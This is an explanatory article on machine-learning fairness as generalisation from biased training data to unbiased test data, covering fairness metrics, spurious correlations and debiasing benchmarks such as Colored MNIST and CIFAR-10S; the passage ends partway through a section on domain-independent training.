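# Fairness as generalisation from biased training data to unbiased test data

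## What the evaluation setting assumes

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how automated predictions treat people who differ in characteristics such as gender, race or age, and of how to keep predictions from depending on those characteristics improperly. The field has no single definition of a fair model. One branch considers a model fair if it can learn from data in which the characteristic is correlated with the right answer and still predict well on data in which it is not.

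Most of the work concerns classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs of people into blond and not blond, or loan applications into likely to be repaid and not. Engineers collect examples together with the right answers, called labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Standard training, which papers usually call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on these training examples and includes no correction for bias.

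A large model can memorise its training examples, so researchers measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on test examples that played no part in training. The source of those test examples determines which kind of generalisation is tested. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program that engineers train on United Nations documents. Testing it on other UN documents is same-distribution testing, because one process produced both sets, so words and sentence lengths occur with the same frequencies in each. Requests from ordinary users are more colloquial and differ in length, so good results on them require generalisation to a different distribution. Arjovsky adds that this harder kind of generalisation is impossible without assumptions about the task, because training data carry no information about arbitrary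 test data.

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which predictions should not improperly depend. Deleting the attribute from the inputs is not enough to prevent this dependence. Stanford MS&E 125's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* gives the usual example, in which ZIP code correlates with both race and the outcome, so a model without a race column can still reproduce racial differences through the ZIP codes. A photograph has no gender column to delete, since signs of gender are spread over the pixels. Benchmarks often use a harmless stand-in for the attribute, such as the colour of a printed digit, because experimenters can control it exactly.

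Much of this literature divides data into groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the common definition of a group as one label combined with one attribute value. Two hair colours and two genders make four groups, one of which is blond men. A demographic group, such as men as a whole, is not a group in this sense. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reports that 95% of the images of blond people in CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, show women. Blond women are called bias-aligned examples because they follow this correlation, and blond men are called bias-conflicting examples because they break it.

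### Scores and fairness criteria

Suppose a hair-colour classifier is right on 98%, 96%, 90% and 40% of the examples in its four groups, and the groups make up 40%, 40%, 19% and 1% of the test data. Its average accuracy is about 95%, which the smallest group hardly affects. Unbiased accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, here 81%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, here 40%.

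Other measures compare demographic groups. Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the sensitive attribute. A value of 1 means the positive class, such as applicants who will repay a loan.

- Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). A bank that approves 30% of the men who apply must approve 30% of the women.
- Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Men and women who would repay get approval equally often, and so do men and women who would default.
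- Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction is correct equally often: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). Among the approved borrowers, men and women repay at the same rate.

Each of these criteria has a weakness. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that a model can satisfy demographic parity by giving positive predictions to the disadvantaged group at random. They add that the criterion is contentious when demographic groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people whose true label is positive. Equalised odds takes the true label into account, but only makes sense if the labels are unbiased. When base rates differ, a useful model generally cannot satisfy all three criteria together.

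### Three aims

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) identifies three aims in fairness research, which call for different methods, metrics and benchmarks.

Some of the earliest work tries to equalise a statistic across demographic groups, typically one of the rates above. Fair representation learning came from this work. It trains a model so that its internal features carry no information about the sensitive attribute, and was originally intended to achieve demographic parity. Researchers with this aim treat fairness as a trade-off with accuracy. A method may reach equality by making predictions worse for some or all demographic groups, an effect known as levelling down. For example, a screening program that misses more tumours in women than in men could meet the criterion by missing more of them in men, which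 would help nobody.

In fields such as medical diagnosis, researchers have moved towards a different aim, the best possible performance for every demographic group on data from the same distribution as the training data. In one version, they minimise the error of whichever group fares worst, an idea that Barrainkua and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls. Fair representation learning has done badly in benchmarks of this kind, and Jones and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why.

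If the test data contain the same bias as the training data, the model that reproduces the bias most faithfully may get the best score. This is the reason for aiming to generalise from a biased training set to an unbiased test set. Fairness then becomes a problem of distribution shift, meaning a difference between training and test data, and the fair model is the one that performs best for each demographic group on the unbiased test data.

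In this setting, a test distribution is unbiased if attribute and label are statistically independent, so knowing someone's gender doesn't help predict their hair colour. For example, a test set of 200 blond people and 800 others is unbiased if half the blond people and half the others are women. A uniform test distribution must also give every group equal weight, so that average accuracy and unbiased accuracy are equal.

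Jones and colleagues use a related definition. They divide the input into features caused by the underlying condition and features caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the pixels of the lesion and the pigmentation of the skin around it. A distribution is unbiased in their sense if pigmentation adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion pixels are known. The two definitions usually agree in simple benchmarks, but they can differ. For example, if the lesion pixels fully determined the diagnosis, the distribution would be unbiased in this sense even if base rates differed by race.

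Jones and colleagues object that papers often leave their aim implicit, so methods built for one aim are included in evaluations of another. They do not argue that any one aim is right, since that takes ethical knowledge of the application. Some papers mix aims deliberately. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) study how to compress a large training set into a small synthetic one without harming minorities. In one experiment, whether a training image is in colour or greyscale correlates with its class, while the test split is balanced across groups. They report both accuracy and the largest gap in equalised odds, so they apply a measure of parity to a test of generalisation.

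### Why a random split hides reliance on the attribute

Researchers usually obtain test data by shuffling a dataset and setting part of it aside. Apart from chance, each group then has the same share in the training and test data, and any correlation between attribute and label in training also holds in the test data. A model that exploits this correlation gains as much at test time as it did in training. Barrainkua and colleagues note that most evaluations of fairness methods still use test data from the same distribution as the training data.

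For example, suppose a training set of 10,000 examples has two classes of equal size and two attribute values, and 95% of the examples are bias-aligned. The two aligned groups then have 4,750 members each, and the two conflicting groups have 250 each. A level of 95% is realistic for this literature, since *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses three standard benchmarks at that level. An attribute model uses only the attribute and predicts the class that usually goes with it. A feature model ignores the attribute and uses a feature that really belongs to the class, but the feature is noisy and gives the right answer in 85% of cases in every group.

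| Measure | Attribute model | Feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, random split | 95% | 85% |
| Average accuracy, uniform test | 50% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 85% |
| Equalised-odds gap, either test | 100 points | 0 points |
| Demographic-parity gap, random split | 100 points | 63 points |
| Demographic-parity gap, uniform test | 100 points | 0 points |

The attribute model classifies every aligned example correctly and every conflicting one incorrectly. Its accuracy is therefore 95% on the random split and 50% on a uniform test, where half the examples conflict. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, in both conflicting groups.

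On the random split, even the feature model violates demographic parity by a wide margin (lower rows of the table), although it does not use the attribute. This is because 95% of people with one attribute value are positive, compared with 5% of those with the other, so any model that is right most of the time must give them positive predictions at different rates. The feature model also violates predictive parity, since its positive predictions are correct 99% of the time for one demographic group and 23% of the time for the other. Both gaps vanish on the uniform test, where the base rates are equal. Equalised odds depends only on the predictions within each combination of attribute value and true label, so the proportions of these combinations do not affect it.

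Standard training would favour the attribute model because the attribute is more often right when the two cues disagree. In the training data, the attribute is right and the feature wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The attribute is therefore right in about 77% of disagreements, so the classifier with the lowest average error always follows it and gets no benefit from the feature. Real networks usually end up using some blend of cues, but the objective itself favours the attribute, and a better optimiser or more data of the same kind would not change that.

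A random test split does contain some evidence of the problem. About 50 of 1,000 test examples are bias-conflicting, and the attribute model gets all of them wrong. To see this, researchers need a record of the attribute and enough bias-conflicting examples to measure. These examples can be scarce. The CelebA test split, for instance, has only 180 blond men. If every example is bias-aligned, the split contains no such evidence. The average score, which is what most people compare, doesn't reveal the problem in either case.

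### The test distribution decides the ranking

Let r be the share of test examples that are bias-aligned. If a model has accuracy a on aligned examples and c on conflicting ones, its average accuracy is

accuracy(r) = r × a + (1 − r) × c.

For the attribute model, a = 1 and c = 0, so accuracy(r) = r. For the feature model, a and c are both 0.85, so accuracy(r) = 0.85 for every r. The attribute model is therefore more accurate when r is above 0.85, and the feature model is more accurate when r is below it. Changing r can reverse their ranking even though the models themselves stay the same.

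Papers often call r the correlation, but with equal classes and a balanced attribute, the ordinary correlation coefficient is 2r − 1. This is 0.90 in the training data, 0.70 at the crossing point and 0 on the uniform test. Below r = 0.5 the correlation is negative, and at r = 0 the attribute model gets every example wrong. Some experimenters include such a case. For example, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* uses three versions of its digit data: one with the training correlation, one without it and one with a different correlation.

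So the arithmetic alone does not justify preferring a uniform test. Any r below 0.85 would produce the same ranking, with a different margin. If r is 0.9 among the model's eventual users, the attribute model will make fewer mistakes, 10% against 15%, but all of them will fall on people who do not fit the pattern.

Such reversals also occur in real data. Researchers who compare many models often find "accuracy on the line", meaning that the models that do better on same-distribution data also do better on shifted data. A random split would rank models correctly if this always held, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the opposite relation in several datasets. They warn that studies which select models by same-distribution performance will then miss the best ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025),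 in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to turn the relation negative.

The benchmarks may also make the reassuring pattern look more common than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and find that most of the leading benchmarks appear not to meet them. In the example above, new test photographs from a different camera, with r still at 0.95, are a shift, but the attribute model still wins. It also wins if r falls to 0.90. Only a large enough change in the relation between attribute and label exposes the model's reliance on the attribute. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, calls a change in that relation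 "dependence shift" and distinguishes it from "demographic shift", in which the proportion of a group, such as women, in the population changes. Accuracy on the line can also be an artefact of averaging over very different kinds of test examples, according to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

### Two reasons for calling a correlation spurious

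Someone has to decide that the correlation in the training data should be absent from the test data. The usual justification is that the correlation is spurious, but "spurious" has more than one meaning. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link between the two variables. That definition is of limited help to people who build predictors. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet the brightness would be a fair guide to the tide.

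Machine-learning researchers seldom define "spurious" correlations causally. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 44% of the papers, was that it does not generalise to unseen data. In 28%, the reason was that using it does social or ethical harm. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task or that a human would not use it, and many papers gave more than one reason. The difference between generalisation and harm matters most for what counts as an unbiased test.

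The claim that a correlation will not hold at deployment is a prediction. For example, cows often stand on grass in photographs and camels on sand, but a farmer's camera may well photograph a cow on a beach. Data from the deployment setting can show that such a prediction is wrong. The prediction also has to specify that setting, which researchers rarely do, as Bell and Wang observe. No model can generalise to every possible distribution, because for any correlation there is some distribution in which it does not hold.

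Saying that a correlation should not be used is a value judgement, which can be justified even if the correlation is perfectly stable. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men. An image generator that draws only female nurses and male executives roughly matches those facts, but people may still have good reason to object. Bell and Wang describe this as a choice between representing the world as it is and as it could be.

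Suppose the correlation in the example is as strong in use as in training, with r at 0.95. If calling it "spurious" was a prediction, the prediction was wrong and the uniform test picked the wrong model, since the feature model has an error rate of 15% and the other model 5%. If it was a value judgement, the choice of the feature model stands despite the ten extra percentage points of error, because that model avoids judging people by the attribute. The feature model's test score is 85% under both readings, but it is meant to forecast performance in the world only under the first.

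Benchmarks do not always fit neatly under either heading. In CelebA, researchers treat the link between hair colour and gender as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang think the link is unlikely to do much representational harm. In medicine, by contrast, disease prevalence may differ between demographic groups for known physiological reasons, and a model that ignored the difference would lose useful information. Jones and colleagues leave the decision to a domain expert, who has to examine the cause of each disparity.

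Suitable test data are hard to find. People rarely know all the biases in a real dataset, and, as Jones and colleagues remark, anyone who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it. Experimenters have therefore mostly created the bias themselves, in synthetic data or by altering real data. This gives them exact control over r, but it is unclear how closely the bias they introduce resembles natural bias.

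## Digits, pets and faces with planted bias

*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gave an early formal definition of the setting. The training and test sets of existing benchmarks usually had the same distribution, so the researchers planted a bias in the training data of three public image collections.

### The mutual-information condition

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among ten colours has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If H(A) is the entropy of the attribute and H(A | Y) is the entropy that remains once the label is known, the mutual information is

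I(A; Y) = H(A) − H(A | Y).

If ten equally common digits each have a colour of their own, the digit settles the colour and the mutual information is the full 3.3 bits. In the two-class example of the previous section, where 95% of examples are bias-aligned, it is about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. It is zero exactly when attribute and label are independent, as in an unbiased test distribution. The condition that Kim and colleagues set is

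I(A; Y) in training ≫ I(A; Y) at test ≈ 0.

They give no threshold for "much larger" or "near zero", which matters for their face data. They also assume that developers already know which attribute is the problem and have labels or other data that describe it. Some outside information of this kind is necessary, because if every zero in the training data is red, a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both classify the training zeros perfectly. A network is likely to learn the colour rule because colour is easier to extract.

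### How the experimenters planted the bias

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale. Colored MNIST gives each digit a mean colour, such as crimson for zeros and teal for ones. For each training image, a program drew the colour from a normal distribution around that digit's mean. For each test image, it drew the colour around one of the ten means picked at random, so colour and digit are independent. Kim and colleagues checked this in a supplement. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average red value for each digit lies between 145 and 152 in the test images, while in the training images it ranges from 29 to 225 across digits.

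The variance of the normal distribution controls the strength of the bias. A small variance keeps the ten colours apart, so colour is a reliable cue to the digit. A large variance makes the colours overlap, but every training zero still gets its colour from the distribution centred on crimson.

The pets come from a competition dataset with 25,000 labelled training photographs of dogs and cats. The researchers sorted the animals by hand into bright, dark and other, and dropped the last category, which included dalmatians. One training set contains 10,047 bright dogs and dark cats, and the other contains 6,738 dark dogs and bright cats. A network trained on either set can be tested on the other, where the link between colour and species is reversed.

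The scheme for the faces comes from Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*. They used photographs of actors from the film website IMDb, in which the women tend to be younger than the men. Their "extreme bias 1" set (EB1) exaggerates this pattern by including only women up to 30 and men over 40, and EB2 reverses it by including only older women and younger men. Kim and colleagues adopted the scheme with nearly the same age limits. A network learns to predict either gender or age, and the other is the unwanted attribute.

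IMDb's labels contain many errors, so the researchers kept a photograph only if the age and gender estimates of existing networks agreed with its labels. This left 112,340 of 460,723 images. The filter removes mislabelled images, but probably also faces whose age or gender such networks tend to misjudge.

### Removing an attribute adversarially

The method in *Learning Not to Learn* splits the classifier into two networks and adds a third. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a label predictor turns the features into a class. The extra network, an attribute predictor, tries to recover the unwanted attribute from the same features. Training is "adversarial" because the extractor and the attribute predictor have opposed goals. It works roughly as follows:

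1. The extractor and the label predictor train on the labels as usual. Early on, they rely heavily on the planted attribute.
2. The attribute predictor learns to read the attribute off the features.
3. The extractor changes so that the attribute predictor does worse. Training normally adjusts a network in the direction that lowers an error. A technique called gradient reversal flips the sign of the signal from the attribute predictor, so the extractor moves in the direction that raises that predictor's error.
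4. The networks keep training against each other until the attribute predictor can no longer do its job.

The justification uses mutual information again, this time between the attribute and the features F. It equals H(A) − H(A | F), and since the data fix H(A), the extractor can only reduce it by raising H(A | F), the uncertainty that remains after seeing the features. Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly, so the attribute predictor's own uncertainty stands in for it. The full objective is

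label error − λ × entropy of the attribute prediction − μ × attribute-prediction error.

The extractor and the label predictor minimise this sum, while the attribute predictor minimises its own error. The constants λ and μ set how heavily the removal is weighted. The attribute predictor needs labels for age and gender, but for colour it only has to reproduce a shrunken copy of the image with its colours rounded to eight levels.

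Alvi and colleagues had already used a similar alternating scheme. Their "confusion loss" pushes the attribute predictor's output towards equal probabilities for all attribute values. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict age while removing information about gender, ancestral origin and head pose. A classifier recovered gender from the features of an ordinary age network with 99% accuracy. After the removal, accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

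The objective penalises even ideal features. In the biased training data, identifying an image as a zero from its shape also reveals that it is probably crimson, so a perfect shape detector has high mutual information with colour. In EB1, age completely determines gender, so features with no information about age would have none about gender either, and the label predictor could only guess. The method therefore depends on a compromise between the terms of the objective. Adversarial training later failed on CIFAR-10S, the benchmark in the next section.

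### Results on the three datasets

On the digits, the adversarial method beat both standard training and the confusion loss at every strength of bias. It also roughly matched a network that saw only greyscale images, which is about the best one could expect from removing colour. When the researchers recoloured the test digits with one mean colour at a time, the standard network often answered with the digit that had that colour in training. It also mixed up ones and threes, whose training colours were similar shades of blue-green.

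The table gives accuracy in percent for the pets and faces. The confusion-loss scores come from a reimplementation by Kim and colleagues.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Standard training | Confusion loss | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | Bright dogs, dark cats | Opposite split | 75.0 | 85.3 | 90.3 |
| | | Test set | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Dog or cat | Dark dogs, bright cats | Opposite split | 66.5 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
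| | | Test set | 85.2 | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| Gender | EB1 | EB2 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| | | Test set | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Gender | EB2 | EB1 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| | | Test set | 69.8 | 69.9 | 74.5 |
| Age | EB1 | EB2 | 54.3 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| | | Test set | 77.2 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| Age | EB2 | EB1 | 48.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 |
| | | Test set | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 |

Greyscale conversion helped less with the pets than with the digits, because a greyscale photograph still shows whether an animal is bright or dark. For networks trained on bright dogs and dark cats, it raised accuracy on the opposite split from 75.0% to 83.7%, compared with 90.3% for the adversarial method.

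The gains in gender prediction were much smaller, and even 68.0% is a poor score for a task with two classes. Kim and colleagues presume the gains were smaller because age and gender are not completely independent, so removing information about one may also remove something useful for predicting the other. With digits, colour has nothing to do with shape, so unlearning it can only help. They conclude that developers need to understand a particular bias before they remove it.

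This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Alvi and colleagues reported much larger gains in gender accuracy with the confusion loss, from 70% to 86% after training on EB1 and from 62% to 82% after training on EB2. They used a network pretrained on faces, while the later study started from one pretrained on everyday objects. The two studies also used different cleaning procedures and test sets, so some of the later study's difficulty may have come from its set-up.

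### How unbiased the test sets were

Only the digits clearly meet the mutual-information condition. For the pets, the researchers used all 12,500 images of the competition's test set, which they describe as free of colour bias but did nothing to balance. Of the 16,785 training photographs with clearly bright or dark animals, 10,047 (60%) showed bright dogs or dark cats. If the test photographs have a similar mix, a network trained on that combination has an advantage.

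The competition had also never released the test labels, so the researchers trained another network on all 25,000 training images and used its predictions as the test labels. The test scores for pets therefore measure agreement with that network, including any mistakes it made. The scores on the opposite split are unaffected because those photographs came with labels.

The face test set is 20% of the cleaned images, restricted to the two age ranges. Kim and colleagues don't mention balancing it. The remaining images gave 36,004 faces for EB1 and 16,800 for EB2, so 68% of these faces followed the EB1 pattern. If the test set has the same proportions, and if both genders and both age ranges are equally common, the mutual information at test is about 0.1 bits. Even this small amount has a large effect on the scores.

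The formula from the previous section, accuracy(r) = r × a + (1 − r) × c, gives the size of the test set's effect on the scores. The standard gender network trained on EB1 scores 84.4% on the test set and 59.9% on EB2, and the EB2 score serves as an estimate of c. If 68% of the test faces are bias-aligned (r = 0.68), the network's accuracy on those faces must be about 96%. If r were 0.5, that accuracy would have to be 109%, so the test set is very unlikely to have been balanced. For the standard network trained on EB2, r is 0.32, and the same calculation gives about 95%. On a balanced test set, the two networks would score about 78% and 77%, so almost all of the 15-point difference between their published test scores comes from the composition of the test set.

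The test set's composition also distorts the apparent benefit of the adversarial method. On the published test set, the method raises gender accuracy by 2.2 points after training on EB1 and 4.8 points after training on EB2. On a balanced test set, both gains would be about 3.8 points. Alvi and colleagues had avoided this problem by using equal numbers of men and women in every age category of their test set.

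### Bias as a controlled ratio

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) set the strength of the bias by fixing the share of bias-aligned training images at 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5%, rather than by varying the noise in the colours. They gave the remaining digits the colour of a different class. This is more practical than the earlier version because the training data contain a known number of bias-conflicting examples from which a method can learn.

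They scored each method on two test sets. The unbiased set has equally many images from each of the 100 groups formed by ten digits and ten colours. Ten of those groups are bias-aligned, so colour matches digit in 10% of the images, as it would by chance. The other test set contains only the bias-conflicting images.

Their method is based on the observation that a correlation in the training data does harm only if the attribute is easier to learn than the label. With 99% of the examples bias-aligned, a network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on the unbiased set, compared with 96.4% after unbiased training. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading attribute, the same correlation barely reduced accuracy. In the harmful case, the error on bias-aligned examples falls quickly at the start of training, while the error on bias-conflicting examples first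 rises.

This difference makes it possible to find likely bias-conflicting examples without colour labels. The method trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased: its loss function gives more weight to examples on which it already assigns a high probability to the right answer, so it exaggerates whatever it learned first. The other is meant to be unbiased, and gives each example the weight

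W = loss of biased network / (loss of biased network + loss of unbiased network).

For example, a red seven might have a loss of 4 in the biased network and 1 in the other, which gives it a weight of 0.8. A typical red zero, with losses of 0.05 and 0.5, gets a weight of about 0.09. The method needs the exaggeration to work. When the researchers trained the biased network in the ordinary way, accuracy at 99% fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than standard training.

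| Bias-aligned share in training | Standard training, unbiased set | *Learning from Failure*, unbiased set | Standard training, conflicting set | *Learning from Failure*, conflicting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 75.2% | 85.8% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 58.1% | 80.7% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 44.8% | 74.2% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 28.2% | 63.5% |

With 99.5% of the training data bias-aligned, the best competing method, which had access to colour labels, reached 59.7% on the unbiased set. A tenth of the unbiased set is bias-aligned, so the last row implies that standard training correctly classifies nearly all bias-aligned digits, while *Learning from Failure* correctly classifies only about 62%. On a random split of the training data, standard training would therefore score about 37 points higher.

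A method that relies on a strong bias can also perform poorly when the bias is weak. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) varies the strength of the correlation in Colored MNIST and finds that the performance of *Learning from Failure* rises and then falls as the bias grows. Developers rarely know how biased their data are, so the paper recommends that researchers also test such methods on unbiased training data.

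### Later scores on coloured digits

The scores from 2018 and 2020 are now out of date, but later papers kept using the datasets. In *EnD*, Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021) replaced adversarial training with a direct penalty on the features. The penalty pushes apart the features of images that share an attribute value and pulls together those of images with the same label but different attribute values. On the face splits of Kim and colleagues, gender accuracy was slightly lower than theirs after training on EB1 (65.5% on EB2) but higher after training on EB2 (69.4% on EB1). Age accuracy on the opposite splits was 76.0% and 74.3%, more than ten points above the adversarial method. The dependence between age and gender therefore cannot fully explain why the earlier gains were small.

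Tartaglione and colleagues also used digits on coloured backgrounds, in an early dataset called Biased MNIST. With 99.5% of the training images bias-aligned, their method raised accuracy on an unbiased test set from 72.1% to 93.9%. In *Learning from Failure*, which used coloured digits and a simpler network, standard training scored 35.3% at the same ratio. The ratio alone does not determine how hard a benchmark is, so scores from different versions should not be ranked together.

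Even on a single version of the dataset, scores for the same method vary between papers. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) lists *Learning from Failure* at 52.5% with 0.5% bias-conflicting examples, eleven points below the original result. The paper's own method takes two batches of training examples, one as biased as the dataset and one less biased, and extrapolates from the difference between their gradients. It reached 77.3% without colour labels and 77.8% with them. Sampling every group equally often, which also requires the labels, scored 77.7%, so the extrapolation added almost nothing when labels were available.

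In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) removed all bias-conflicting examples from the training data. On the fully biased digits, a network with standard training classified 0.6% of the bias-conflicting test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, because it almost always classified by colour. None of seven earlier methods exceeded 3%. *BiasEdit* reached 91.3% on these images and 96.6% on the bias-aligned ones. It uses a pretrained model to describe the training images in words, picks out the attribute most informative about each class, and uses an image editor to produce the missing combinations of class and attribute.

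This is consistent with the argument that fully biased data cannot distinguish colour from shape, because the pretrained models supply outside information and the method excludes the class itself from the list of possible biases. The method assumes that the classifier should not use the most informative remaining attribute, which is a safe assumption for coloured digits but could be wrong elsewhere.

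Seo and colleagues also criticise how earlier papers chose the final network from the many versions produced during training. Some researchers picked the version that scored best on the bias-conflicting test images. On a later Dogs & Cats benchmark, this protocol gave a method called SelecMix 81.0% on bias-conflicting animals but only 29.0% on bias-aligned ones. Such a network has largely replaced the planted correlation with its opposite. Selecting the version on data with the training bias, which doesn't require the test set, gave 32.4% on bias-conflicting animals and 72.3% on bias-aligned ones. The problem is easy to miss when only results on bias-conflicting images are reported. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) calls a Dogs & Cats test set of this kind "unbiased", although colour still predicts the animal perfectly in such a set, with the training correlation reversed.

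Other recent papers use different measures from the averages above. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 95.1% worst-group accuracy on coloured digits when 1% of training examples are bias-conflicting. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) examines the features directly, as the early work on attribute removal did. On digits with two background colours, a simple classifier could identify the colour from the features with 100% accuracy before its method was applied and 70.2% after, where guessing gives 50%. Digit accuracy was 95.6%, so a network can recognise digits well even though its features still reveal much about the colour.

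## Colour and greyscale images: why the test set is uniform

The pet and face test sets in *Learning Not to Learn* were probably unbalanced, and this distorted the scores. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem by including every test image twice, once in colour and once in greyscale.

Their benchmark, CIFAR-10S (the S stands for "skewed"), starts from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each class has 5,000 training images. The researchers turned 5% of the images grey in five of the classes and 95% grey in the other five. Every class therefore has 4,750 bias-aligned and 250 bias-conflicting images. The mutual information between class and colour is 0.71 bits in the training data and exactly zero in the test data.

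Half of the training images are in colour and the ten classes are equally large, just as in the test data. Only the pairing of class and colour changes, so neither a rare class nor a general shortage of grey images can explain a poor test score. Photographs of men might be harder to classify than photographs of women because of what they show, but the duplicated images avoid this problem because the colour and grey versions show the same object.

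Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the skewed data. It classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly. The same kind of network scored 93.0% on those images when trained only on greyscale images, and 95.1% when trained only on colour images.

The 89.0% is low compared with the other two figures. Discarding the remaining colour from the skewed training set would produce the greyscale one, so the skewed set contains strictly more information, yet standard training produced a worse classifier from it. On the colour test images, the network's predictions were heavily biased towards the five classes that were mostly in colour during training. Wang and colleagues compare this to a network that too often predicts stereotypically female activities for pictures of women.

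### How the correction methods compared

The researchers tested several corrections on the same network. All of the corrections use a record of which training images are in colour. The researchers measured accuracy and also calculated a bias score. For each class, they took the test images that the network assigned to it, found the share that were colour or grey, whichever was more common, and subtracted one half. The bias score is the average of these results over the ten classes. It is 0 if the network assigns equal numbers of colour and grey images to every class, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

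| Method | Colour images | Grey images | Mean accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| Adversarial, gradient reversal | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 0.094 |
| Reducing Bias Amplification | 89.2% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 0.054 |
| Joint classifier, uncorrected | 88.3% | 86.4% | 87.3% | see below |
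| Joint classifier, corrected | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 0.040 |
| Domain-independent, matching classifier only | 89.2% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 0.069 |
| Domain-independent, summed scores | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.004 |

(The paper prints a bias score of 0.844 for the uncorrected joint classifier, which must be a misprint.)

Oversampling shows the network the rare images more often, here 19 times as often, so that every group appears equally often. This helped little because the network had already fitted its training images almost perfectly, and repeating 250 pictures of grey ships provides no new examples. Without random cropping and mirroring to vary the copies, accuracy fell to 79.2%.

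Adversarial training, the approach of the previous section, did worse than no correction at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundant encoding, meaning that useful features also reveal the attribute, as the job "nurse" does on a loan application. To check for a similar effect with colour, they took a network trained only on colour images, where colour could not have been a cue to the class. A simple classifier could still tell from the network's features whether a new image was in colour or grey, with 82% accuracy. Features that are good for recognising objects apparently carry this information anyway, so forcing it out damages them. Even after adversarial training, a simple classifier could still tell colour from grey 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0%.

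### Domain-independent training

The most successful method in the table uses separate classifiers for colour and grey images. "Domain" is the paper's word for an attribute value. The method works as follows:

1. One shared network turns every image into features.
2. Two classifiers, one for colour images and one for grey images, each assign a score to all ten classes on the basis of those features.
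3. During training, each image updates the shared network and the classifier for its own form, but not the other classifier.
4. At test time, both classifiers score every image. The program adds the two scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

Suppose ships are mostly in colour and trucks mostly grey. The colour classifier is trained only on colour images, so it cannot use the presence of colour to tell a ship from a truck. But its training data has 4,750 ships and only 250 trucks, so it learns little about trucks and tends to predict "ship". When the researchers used only the classifier that matched each test image, with an adjustment for these unequal frequencies, accuracy was just 88.9%.

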